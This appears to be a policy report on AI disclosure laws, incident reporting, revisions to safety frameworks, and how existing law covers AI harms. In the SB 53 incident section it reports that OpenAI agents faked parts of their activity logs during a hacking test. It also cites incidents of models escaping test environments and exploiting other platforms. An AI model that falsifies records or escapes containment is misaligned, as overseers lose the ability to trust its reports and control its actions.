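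Without a legal duty, the same logic gives companies a reason not to keep records. Lawyers often advise them not to describe hazards in writing, since an engineer's email about a design fault could help an opponent in court. A company that doesn't look for hazards, or at least keeps no notes, may be safer from lawsuits than one that investigates. Colorado's disclosure duty leaves that incentive in place because it covers only known limitations, whereas a duty to carry out and document an assessment removes much of it.

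Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain how published practices could affect a negligence case. American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, which can be more than its competitors usually do. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. If several AI developers publish that they use a cheap safeguard against theft of their models, a developer without it will struggle to defend that choice.

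Careful companies could gain from rules that require disclosure first. Research on nuclear power found that thorough safety documents can reduce an operator's legal exposure and help it get insurance and loans. Some economic theory also favours this approach. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

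Investors and customers are also supposed to apply pressure by leaving companies whose disclosures look bad. Stanford Law School's critique questions whether such pressure can control technology that might cause mass casualties. Victims also cannot sue under SB 53, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but they would have to prove that the company's carelessness caused their injury.

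Deterrence also fails when a company couldn't pay for the harm. The United States caps the liability of nuclear operators at the most insurance the industry can obtain, so a severe accident could cost far more than the victims would recover. Kierans and colleagues see a similar problem in AI. An AI company worth a few billion dollars has no more to lose from causing $500 billion of damage than $50 billion, and suing it afterwards would not undo any deaths.

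### Getting from the first law to the second

The political argument for requiring disclosure first is that such a law can pass. California's SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed it in July 2025. The privacy committee called the bill a "light-touch approach". Two technology industry groups opposed it, but it became law a year after its stricter predecessor failed.

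A first law can also make a second easier to introduce. Sahoo and Chhawacharia argue in *The Last Vote* (2025) that governments can't impose full AI oversight at once, because regulators lack technical skills, industry resists and the public often pays little attention before a crisis. Starting small lets officials learn on the job and gives supporters early successes to cite. Their plan moves from voluntary cooperation to compulsory rules for high-risk uses after two years.

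Some companies fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules and call it a slippery slope. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if elected politicians read the disclosures and were persuaded by them, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

Critics of requiring disclosure first worry that further duties will never follow. The Assembly committee proposed requiring annual outside audits from 2030, a late date chosen because there were few AI auditors and the auditing industry needed time to grow. The sponsors gave up the audits in the final bill, which is partly why the disclosure requirements passed easily.

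Illinois gives some support to the optimists, since it put its audit requirement in the same statute as its reporting duties. The audit will begin on a set date unless lawmakers or the courts stop it, whereas California would have to pass a new law to require one. But the EU's postponement and Colorado's repeal show that setting a date in a statute does not guarantee that a duty will take effect on time, or at all.

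Disclosure could reduce the demand for further rules. If the first reports contain nothing alarming, opponents of those rules can cite them as proof that the industry is safe, although the companies decided what to test. The public may also take time to accept a stricter rule. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and a 1984 poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws making people wear them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that there is much less time for such a debate over AI.

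### What economists say about learning first

Economists have studied a closely related decision, which is how quickly to adopt a technology whose dangers nobody yet knows. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to be dangerous, and if disaster strikes some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should switch only when

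**yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L**

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is everything the sector would lose, now and in the future, by being stuck.

In the worked example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. For the least harmful sector, L equals 50 years of current output, so the expected yearly loss from using the technology is a quarter of the sector's annual output. For the most harmful sector, the expected yearly loss is about 1.7 times annual output. At the start, the new technology is no better than the old one, so no sector should switch.

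Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous. On these numbers, it falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty such years and 3% after forty. Meanwhile the gains from switching grow, and sectors adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where it would do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

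Acemoglu and Lensman base these figures on rough assumptions and ask readers to interpret them with caution. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology.

In this model, the government delays use of the technology, whereas a disclosure-first law delays the safety rule and lets companies keep selling. The model therefore gives little support to requiring disclosure first when harm is severe and hard to reverse. It also predicts that companies will adopt the technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. They may even start with the sectors where society has most to lose. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy.

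If a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm sectors choose whether to adopt the technology, while making high-harm sectors wait until it has a safer record. They cite the EU's list of high-risk uses as a similar approach. But the EU has let companies keep selling software for those uses while it postpones the duties.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that time alone reveals a technology's harms. If people discover faults only by using a technology, delaying its use also delays the discovery. A government may then do better to allow the technology early, monitor it closely and withdraw it if it proves harmful. This is the strongest economic case for requiring disclosure first, but it holds only if the technology can be withdrawn.

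### A small example

A simplified version of Gans's model shows why. Suppose a new AI product would bring its users benefits worth €10 million a year, but has a 40% chance of a hidden fault that would cause €30 million of harm a year. The government counts benefits and harms over the next two years and ignores interest.

If the government allows the sale at once, the average result for the first year is 10 − (40% × 30), a loss of €2 million. Users' reports reveal any fault by the end of that year, and the government stops the sale if there is one. The second year is worth €10 million if there is no fault, which has a 60% chance, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth €6 million on average. The average total over the two years is a gain of €4 million.

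If the government can't stop the product once it is on the market, the second year brings another average loss of €2 million, for a total of €4 million. The reports arrive just as quickly, but they are useless because nobody can act on them.

| Government's choice | The product can be withdrawn | The product can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the sale; reports reveal any fault within a year | +€4 million | −€4 million |
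| Allow the sale; no information arrives for two years | −€4 million | −€4 million |
| Hold the product back for a year of tests that reveal any fault | +€6 million | +€6 million |

In this example, a permanent ban is worth zero, and allowing the sale is better only when the information comes quickly and the government can use it. Testing before release does even better, but only because the tests in the example always find the fault, while real tests miss some.

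The better choice also depends on how likely a fault is. At a 10% chance, allowing the sale would be worth €16 million if the product could later be withdrawn and €14 million if it could not, compared with €9 million for delaying it a year. Holding back every product with a small chance of a moderate fault would cost more than it saved.

However, a government that can stop a product may not be able to undo its harm. If the chance of a fault is still 10%, but the fault causes €300 million of harm in the first year, allowing the sale now leads to an average loss of €11 million, even if the government withdraws the product promptly. Requiring disclosure first therefore works best when the harm done before anyone notices the fault is small, or when the company can compensate for it.

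### Releasing a technology in stages

Governments can also allow a limited release. If a product can't be withdrawn and has a 30% chance of the original fault, the best choice in Gans's model is to release it to a little under 60% of users in the first year. That limits how many people are stuck with a bad product and still gives a good chance of finding the fault. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar plan in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or should start in a sandbox, then uses what it learns to approve or withdraw it.

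In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning through use with learning through time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this cap gives society the best guaranteed result even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. Slower growth also leaves more time for safety research and for building new institutions.

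The cap also helps with the worry about second steps. Many policies that look sensible at first become unattractive to the government later, so companies expect it to change its mind. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the cap is the only one a government would always have reason to follow through on. But the government in their model cares only about society's welfare. A real legislature also faces lobbying, elections and lawsuits, which could lead it to abandon a good plan.

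In all these models, information is valuable because someone can act on it. Under disclosure duties, a published test result can reach a regulator before a product does harm, but an incident report usually comes afterwards. If nobody has the power to slow or stop a release, even an early warning may change nothing unless the company chooses to act.

### Which hazards suit disclosure first

The case for requiring disclosure first is strong when a fault shows up soon after release, outsiders can recognise it, and the company can correct it before anyone suffers a serious loss. A shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy is an example. Customers complain within days, and the shop can correct the answers and repay the people it misled. In such cases, a government loses little by starting with disclosure and adding stricter rules if complaints continue.

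The argument for requiring disclosure first is weaker when victims can't see the fault. If the CV-screening program from Ghent unfairly marks down a candidate, the candidate sees only a rejection. Customers can stop using such a program, but the bias may go unnoticed for years unless someone compares scores across many applicants. Telling candidates that software is involved doesn't produce that comparison, but a duty to test for bias and publish the results would. For hidden harms, what the law requires to be disclosed therefore matters as much as when the duty takes effect.

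Learning from experience works poorly when the harm can't be reversed. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, an incident report within 72 hours won't contain the outbreak. For hazards like these, governments need the information before a model is released, and the power to act on it.

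The information argument therefore applies best where delay is most dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, list scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations as risks with established evidence of harm. Regulators don't need to wait for proof of these harms, although they may still need evidence about which remedies work. The same experts found the evidence unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Regulators know least about these risks and so have the most reason to demand information, but allowing a release in order to obtain it could also do the most harm.

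## What disclosure duties have achieved on their own

The economic case for requiring disclosure before other duties depends on useful information arriving quickly and on someone acting on it. Several disclosure duties now apply without a risk-management duty behind them, so their record can be checked. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such a duty can fail. In the specification gap, the law doesn't require the information needed for its purpose. In the enforcement gap, companies publish nothing, or something inaccurate, because nobody checks. In the impact gap, companies publish accurate information that changes nobody's behaviour.

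### Training-data summaries

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data. Legislators wanted to help Californians choose between products, and supporters also hoped for less bias and better protection of privacy and copyright. The bill first asked for "a description" of the data. After critics worried about feasibility and trade secrets, a committee changed this to "a high-level summary".

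OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents when the law took effect. OpenAI's was short and named broad sources, such as publicly available data, partner data and synthetic data. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item on the statute's list. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

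Shen and colleagues found none of the three documents specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book would need a way to search the training data, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU's AI Act gives her. From Google's statement she can learn only that the data may include some copyrighted material. Disclosure doesn't help a shopper who wants a chatbot trained without personal data either, because the big developers all collect as much of the internet as they can.

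Enforcement is also weak, because AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The Attorney General could probably sue under the state's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that described its data fully might give copyright owners evidence for claims that could cost it far more than those penalties, so a vague summary carries less financial risk.

American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, had the same problem. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

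The EU's version is better designed. The Commission published a template for the summaries in July 2025, so readers can compare companies' summaries, and it can now fine providers that don't comply. It is still hard to say how many do, because older models have until August 2027 and a missing summary may be legal. California has no common format and lets each company post on its own website, so compliance is hard to count there too.

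### New York City's bias audits

The longest-running test is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare how the software treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses such a tool, but it does not have to fix or stop using the tool if the results are bad.

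The audits centre on a figure called the impact ratio. If a program shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign in American discrimination cases.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, each covering under 5% of the employers. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that its software is out of scope. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen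 not to publish them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints about hiring software in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to ask about such tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

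Enforcing this law only in response to complaints works poorly, because a candidate who never received a notice has no reason to think that software rejected her. The employers that comply least therefore receive the fewest complaints.

### SB 53's first frameworks

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but its main product, the published safety framework, largely existed already. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), twelve developers worldwide published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies voluntarily pledged to do so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

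SB 53 added a penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators in addition to their existing safety policies, Anthropic in December 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026.

In February the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

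The second dispute concerns a plainer promise in OpenAI's May framework. The company committed to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, checked the safety reports for the next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September, and found no tiers in any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

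If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have kept its promise to assess the models and fallen short only on reporting. If it didn't, it may have broken the framework itself, which SB 53 also penalises. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but without the published framework they would have had nothing to compare the releases with. This is probably the best evidence so far that SB 53 does something useful. It also shows how little happens when only the Attorney General can take a company to court, since the February complaint had produced no public ruling by the time the second arrived.

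SB 53 requires developers to regularly summarize the risk from models they use only in-house, but developers have little guidance on what to report, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local, *California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

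### The incident OpenAI did not have to report

Nobody outside the state government will know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53 until California publishes its first totals in 2027. Even then, the Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

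The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first serious test of the reporting duty. A deputy director at the emergency office told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that it did not fall into any of the three categories of reportable incident that require actual harm.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. LawAI thinks the break-in might qualify but finds it far from clear. Some facts suggest that it does. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking ability, and the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. The state would still have had to show that catastrophic risk rose materially, and a company with 15 days to decide whether to report can easily persuade itself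 that the risk did not rise that much.

The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to announce it and let outside researchers investigate. Under the company's terms, the researchers could study 18 days of activity, though OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour earlier, in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own, which SB 53 didn't cover either.

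Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. He then ordered OpenAI to hand over records, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state eventually gained the power to compel answers, but through an investigation prompted by a voluntary announcement.

California is not unusually lax about incident reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

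### A framework that its author can rewrite

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes and justifies any "material modification". The law doesn't define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it doesn't require the state to approve the change.

Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version dropped that figure and compared the pace with "historical rates", though DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". A regulator could have measured the speed of research and checked it against the original figure, but under the new wording would have to argue about what "substantially" means.

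To measure how often this happens, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how firmly the company commits itself. He then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

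The companies' accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general subject but not the particular change, and in the rest it left out the subject altogether. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The table gives the largest revision for each of six companies.

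| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Newly added | Not identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
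| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 75% of changes weaken a commitment, excludes new commitments. With those included, just under half of all material changes weaken a commitment. Zhu also counts a dropped example the same as a dropped safeguard, so the figures can't show whether a framework became less safe overall.

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policy. Zhu wrote the coding rules and also settled the disputes, and no second person coded the changes independently. Different models agreed closely on which changes were material but less closely on whether a company had fully announced them. The broad pattern held in each of Zhu's checks, though the percentages could shift by several points.

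Anthropic's revision is the most discussed. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

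Anthropic explained its main decision openly and at length. But Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision didn't identify 58 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions, but it didn't for this one, the largest.

California could not have stopped the change. The old pledge may never have legally bound Anthropic, because the company had published its separate compliance framework two months earlier. If Anthropic is right that no company can reasonably pause alone, the remedy would be a rule that binds them all, which SB 53 doesn't contain.

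As a smaller fix, Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Readers can learn from a justification why a company revised its framework, but they still have to compare the two versions line by line to find what changed. The EU's code of practice is a little stricter, since its signatories must describe the changes in each version and send it to the AI Office within five business days, but a general description would still meet that requirement.

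### No effect found, or too early to tell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broad measure of openness, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. Part of the fall reflects harder questions. The 2025 edition also came out before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, and only a few months after the EU's rules for new models began, so it shows what companies did under almost no legal pressure. A later edition will be a fairer measure of the laws.

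Zhu's figures allow a rough comparison before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Among revisions with a company account of the changes, the accounts failed to identify 60% of the material changes in the three completed before that date and 67% in the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse or that it had no effect.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, a month after SB 53 took effect, said it was too early to judge how well rules of this kind work. That still seems right for the frontier laws. The same caution applies to AB 2013, since Shen and colleagues were reading companies' first attempts at disclosure.

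New York City's law has been in effect much longer. In its first two and a half years, a study and a state audit both found little visible compliance and hardly any enforcement. Neither measured whether hiring software in the city became less biased, which would be hard to do with so few published bias audits.

Disclosure was also supposed to prepare the way for stricter rules, and there California has moved. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and say it should not be the last step. Eight days after they published, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that go well beyond disclosure:

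- safety standards that the state sets, in place of each company's own
- independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy models
- wider incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown
- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Making the November recommendations mandatory would still take further legislation.

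This change of mind is hard to attribute to SB 53's reports. The governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. The public learned of the best-known incident from a company's voluntary statement, and state officials then said that the law had not required a report.

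## Harms from automated decisions, products and consumer AI during the gap

Until the new AI duties apply, people harmed by AI have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination, data protection, product safety and negligence. How much these laws help depends on the harm. Patients hurt by a faulty scanner can use a well-developed body of product law. A rejected job applicant may never find out that software marked her down. Victims of fake sexual images gained protection from a new EU ban this week. Parents of a child harmed by a chatbot mostly have to sue.

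### Hiring software under existing European law

To address bias in hiring and credit software, the AI Act requires testing, documentation and human oversight, and these duties start in December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU depend mainly on data protection and equality law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The company in Ghent could argue that a recruiter always makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a CV score might count as an automated decision if recruiters never look past the top twenty candidates.

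In February 2025 the court ruled for an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The ruling requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data, in terms that person can follow.

The GDPR also requires an employer to assess the risks to people before it starts high-risk processing, which can include scoring job applicants. This is the closest equivalent in current law to Article 9 of the AI Act, but the duty falls on the employer, who usually can't inspect the software, and it doesn't require tests against set accuracy thresholds.

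EU equality law forbids practices that look neutral but put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Once a candidate shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, but those facts are hard to get. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a refusal to tell her anything could count against the company. A candidate marked down by software needs even more information, because bias shows up only across the scores of many applicants.

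The AI Act should eventually make this easier. Article 77, as amended in July, lets equality bodies obtain, through the national market surveillance authority, the documents that companies keep under the Act. But makers of hiring software don't have to create most of those documents until December 2027, and makers of exempt older programs may never have to. The Omnibus also lets employers and welfare offices, like software makers, use sensitive data to check for bias, but it "does not create any obligation" to do so.

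### Suing without the test results

Mobley v. Workday, an American case, is a major test of how older law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that use its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 1.1 billion rejections passed through Workday's software in the period at issue, though that figure doesn't show how many its AI features influenced. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

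Workday does not hire on its customers' behalf, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The case continues under the theory of disparate impact, which concerns whether a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others.

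In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she reasoned it doesn't matter where an applicant lives, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. That could let applicants across the country use California's law.

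Getting evidence has been a bigger obstacle. In May 2026 another judge refused to let the plaintiffs see Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice and the company hadn't given the results to a regulator. The judge held that Workday didn't waive this protection by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. She also ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data and so couldn't be made to produce it, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

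By November, Workday was using the missing evidence in its defence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence its AI ever scored their applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

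A testing duty would probably have changed this dispute. The ruling on confidentiality depended partly on Workday having tested for its lawyers and not for a regulator. It would be harder to keep test results out of court if a statute required them and an authority could demand them. Without such a duty, companies have an incentive to keep the results confidential, and Maatman and co-authors advise them to do so by putting their lawyers in charge of bias testing.

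### Lending law has become weaker

Regulators can also weaken existing law before the new duties take effect. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal access to credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The usual way to detect a biased scoring model is to look for a statistical gap between groups, because a model can be biased without using race or sex as an input and without anyone intending it.

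Lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so a biased mortgage model is easier to challenge than a biased car-loan model in a state with no law of its own. Colorado's new act will help borrowers little. They can't sue under it, and the Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to fix a breach if he thinks it can be fixed, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

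### Welfare, policing and borders

Some of the worst recorded harm from automated decisions involved governments. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay money they didn't have. One of its systems for flagging risky applications used nationality as an indicator. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, almost a year after the scandal brought down the government. Data protection law applied throughout, but the fine came only after families had lost homes and savings.

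A separate data protection directive bars police forces in the EU from leaving decisions that seriously harm someone to software alone, unless a law with safeguards permits it. The AI Act's bans add limits on profiling and live face recognition. They don't cover the most common police use of face recognition, which is comparing a picture from an old recording with a database. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after such a search wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The AI Act treats these searches as high-risk, so the duties to test the software for accuracy and to control its use begin in December 2027. Until then, someone in Europe arrested after a false match could challenge the arrest but couldn't cite any AI-specific accuracy test that the software should have passed.

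Migrants may have the most trouble using the law that exists. Someone refused a visa often lives outside the EU, has little money for a lawyer there and doesn't know what part software played in the decision. In 2020 Britain's Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, but only after campaigners found out about it and went to court. Air passengers have some protection from a 2022 Court of Justice ruling, which held that police screening passenger records against set criteria may not use self-learning systems that change those criteria without human involvement. The AI Act's protection comes late for migrants, since public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line and the EU's large border databases have until the end of that year.

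### Medical devices already have safety law

A program that looks for tumours in chest scans is a medical device under EU law. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a product's life, gather clinical evidence, monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from an independent inspection body. These requirements go beyond what hiring software will face even in 2028.

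The AI Act will add rules for problems specific to AI, which the European Union lists in the Omnibus as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. For a chest-scan program, the rules mean checking whether the training images represent the patients it will be used on, keeping logs and designing the program so that a doctor can overrule it. Current device law may catch a program that performs badly overall, but is less likely to catch one that performs badly for one group of patients. The extra protection is due in August 2028.

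Device law is an incomplete stopgap for two reasons. Some older software that manufacturers once certified themselves may stay on sale without an outside inspection until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied for one in time. The law also covers only software that counts as a device. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition, and it had reached hospitals without a review by the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody can say how many patients it harmed, because a missed warning is hard to tell from a doctor's oversight.

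### Industrial machines under separate rules

In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man to death, apparently after mistaking him for a box. A 2006 EU directive requires manufacturers to identify a machine's dangers and design them out as far as possible, but it does not mention AI. A new Machinery Regulation, due to replace it on 20 January 2027, requires outside inspection of safety components whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning. Factory workers should therefore have some AI-related protection well before the high-risk duties for products begin.

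The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk rules because they might overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead write the AI requirements for manufacturers into that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislature gives it. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

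The delegated acts must reflect most of the AI Act's requirements for manufacturers, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out the Act's duties for deployers, so the Act won't require a factory that uses the machine to assign trained people to oversee it. General workplace safety law will have to cover this.

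The European Union explains in recital 42 that the delegated acts should apply by 2 August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap", since the high-risk rules for other products start that day. That deadline could be missed because the duties now start only if the Commission writes them, whereas under the original arrangement they would have started automatically unless lawmakers postponed them. Once the Commission adopts the acts, the Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the beginning of April 2028. If it is late, or either institution objects, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in their place.

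Until machinery-specific standards exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery rules. The AI Act standards are also late, so this helps only if the standards bodies finish them.

### A new liability law for software

In the EU, people injured by a defective product can already claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The 1985 directive that created this right left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

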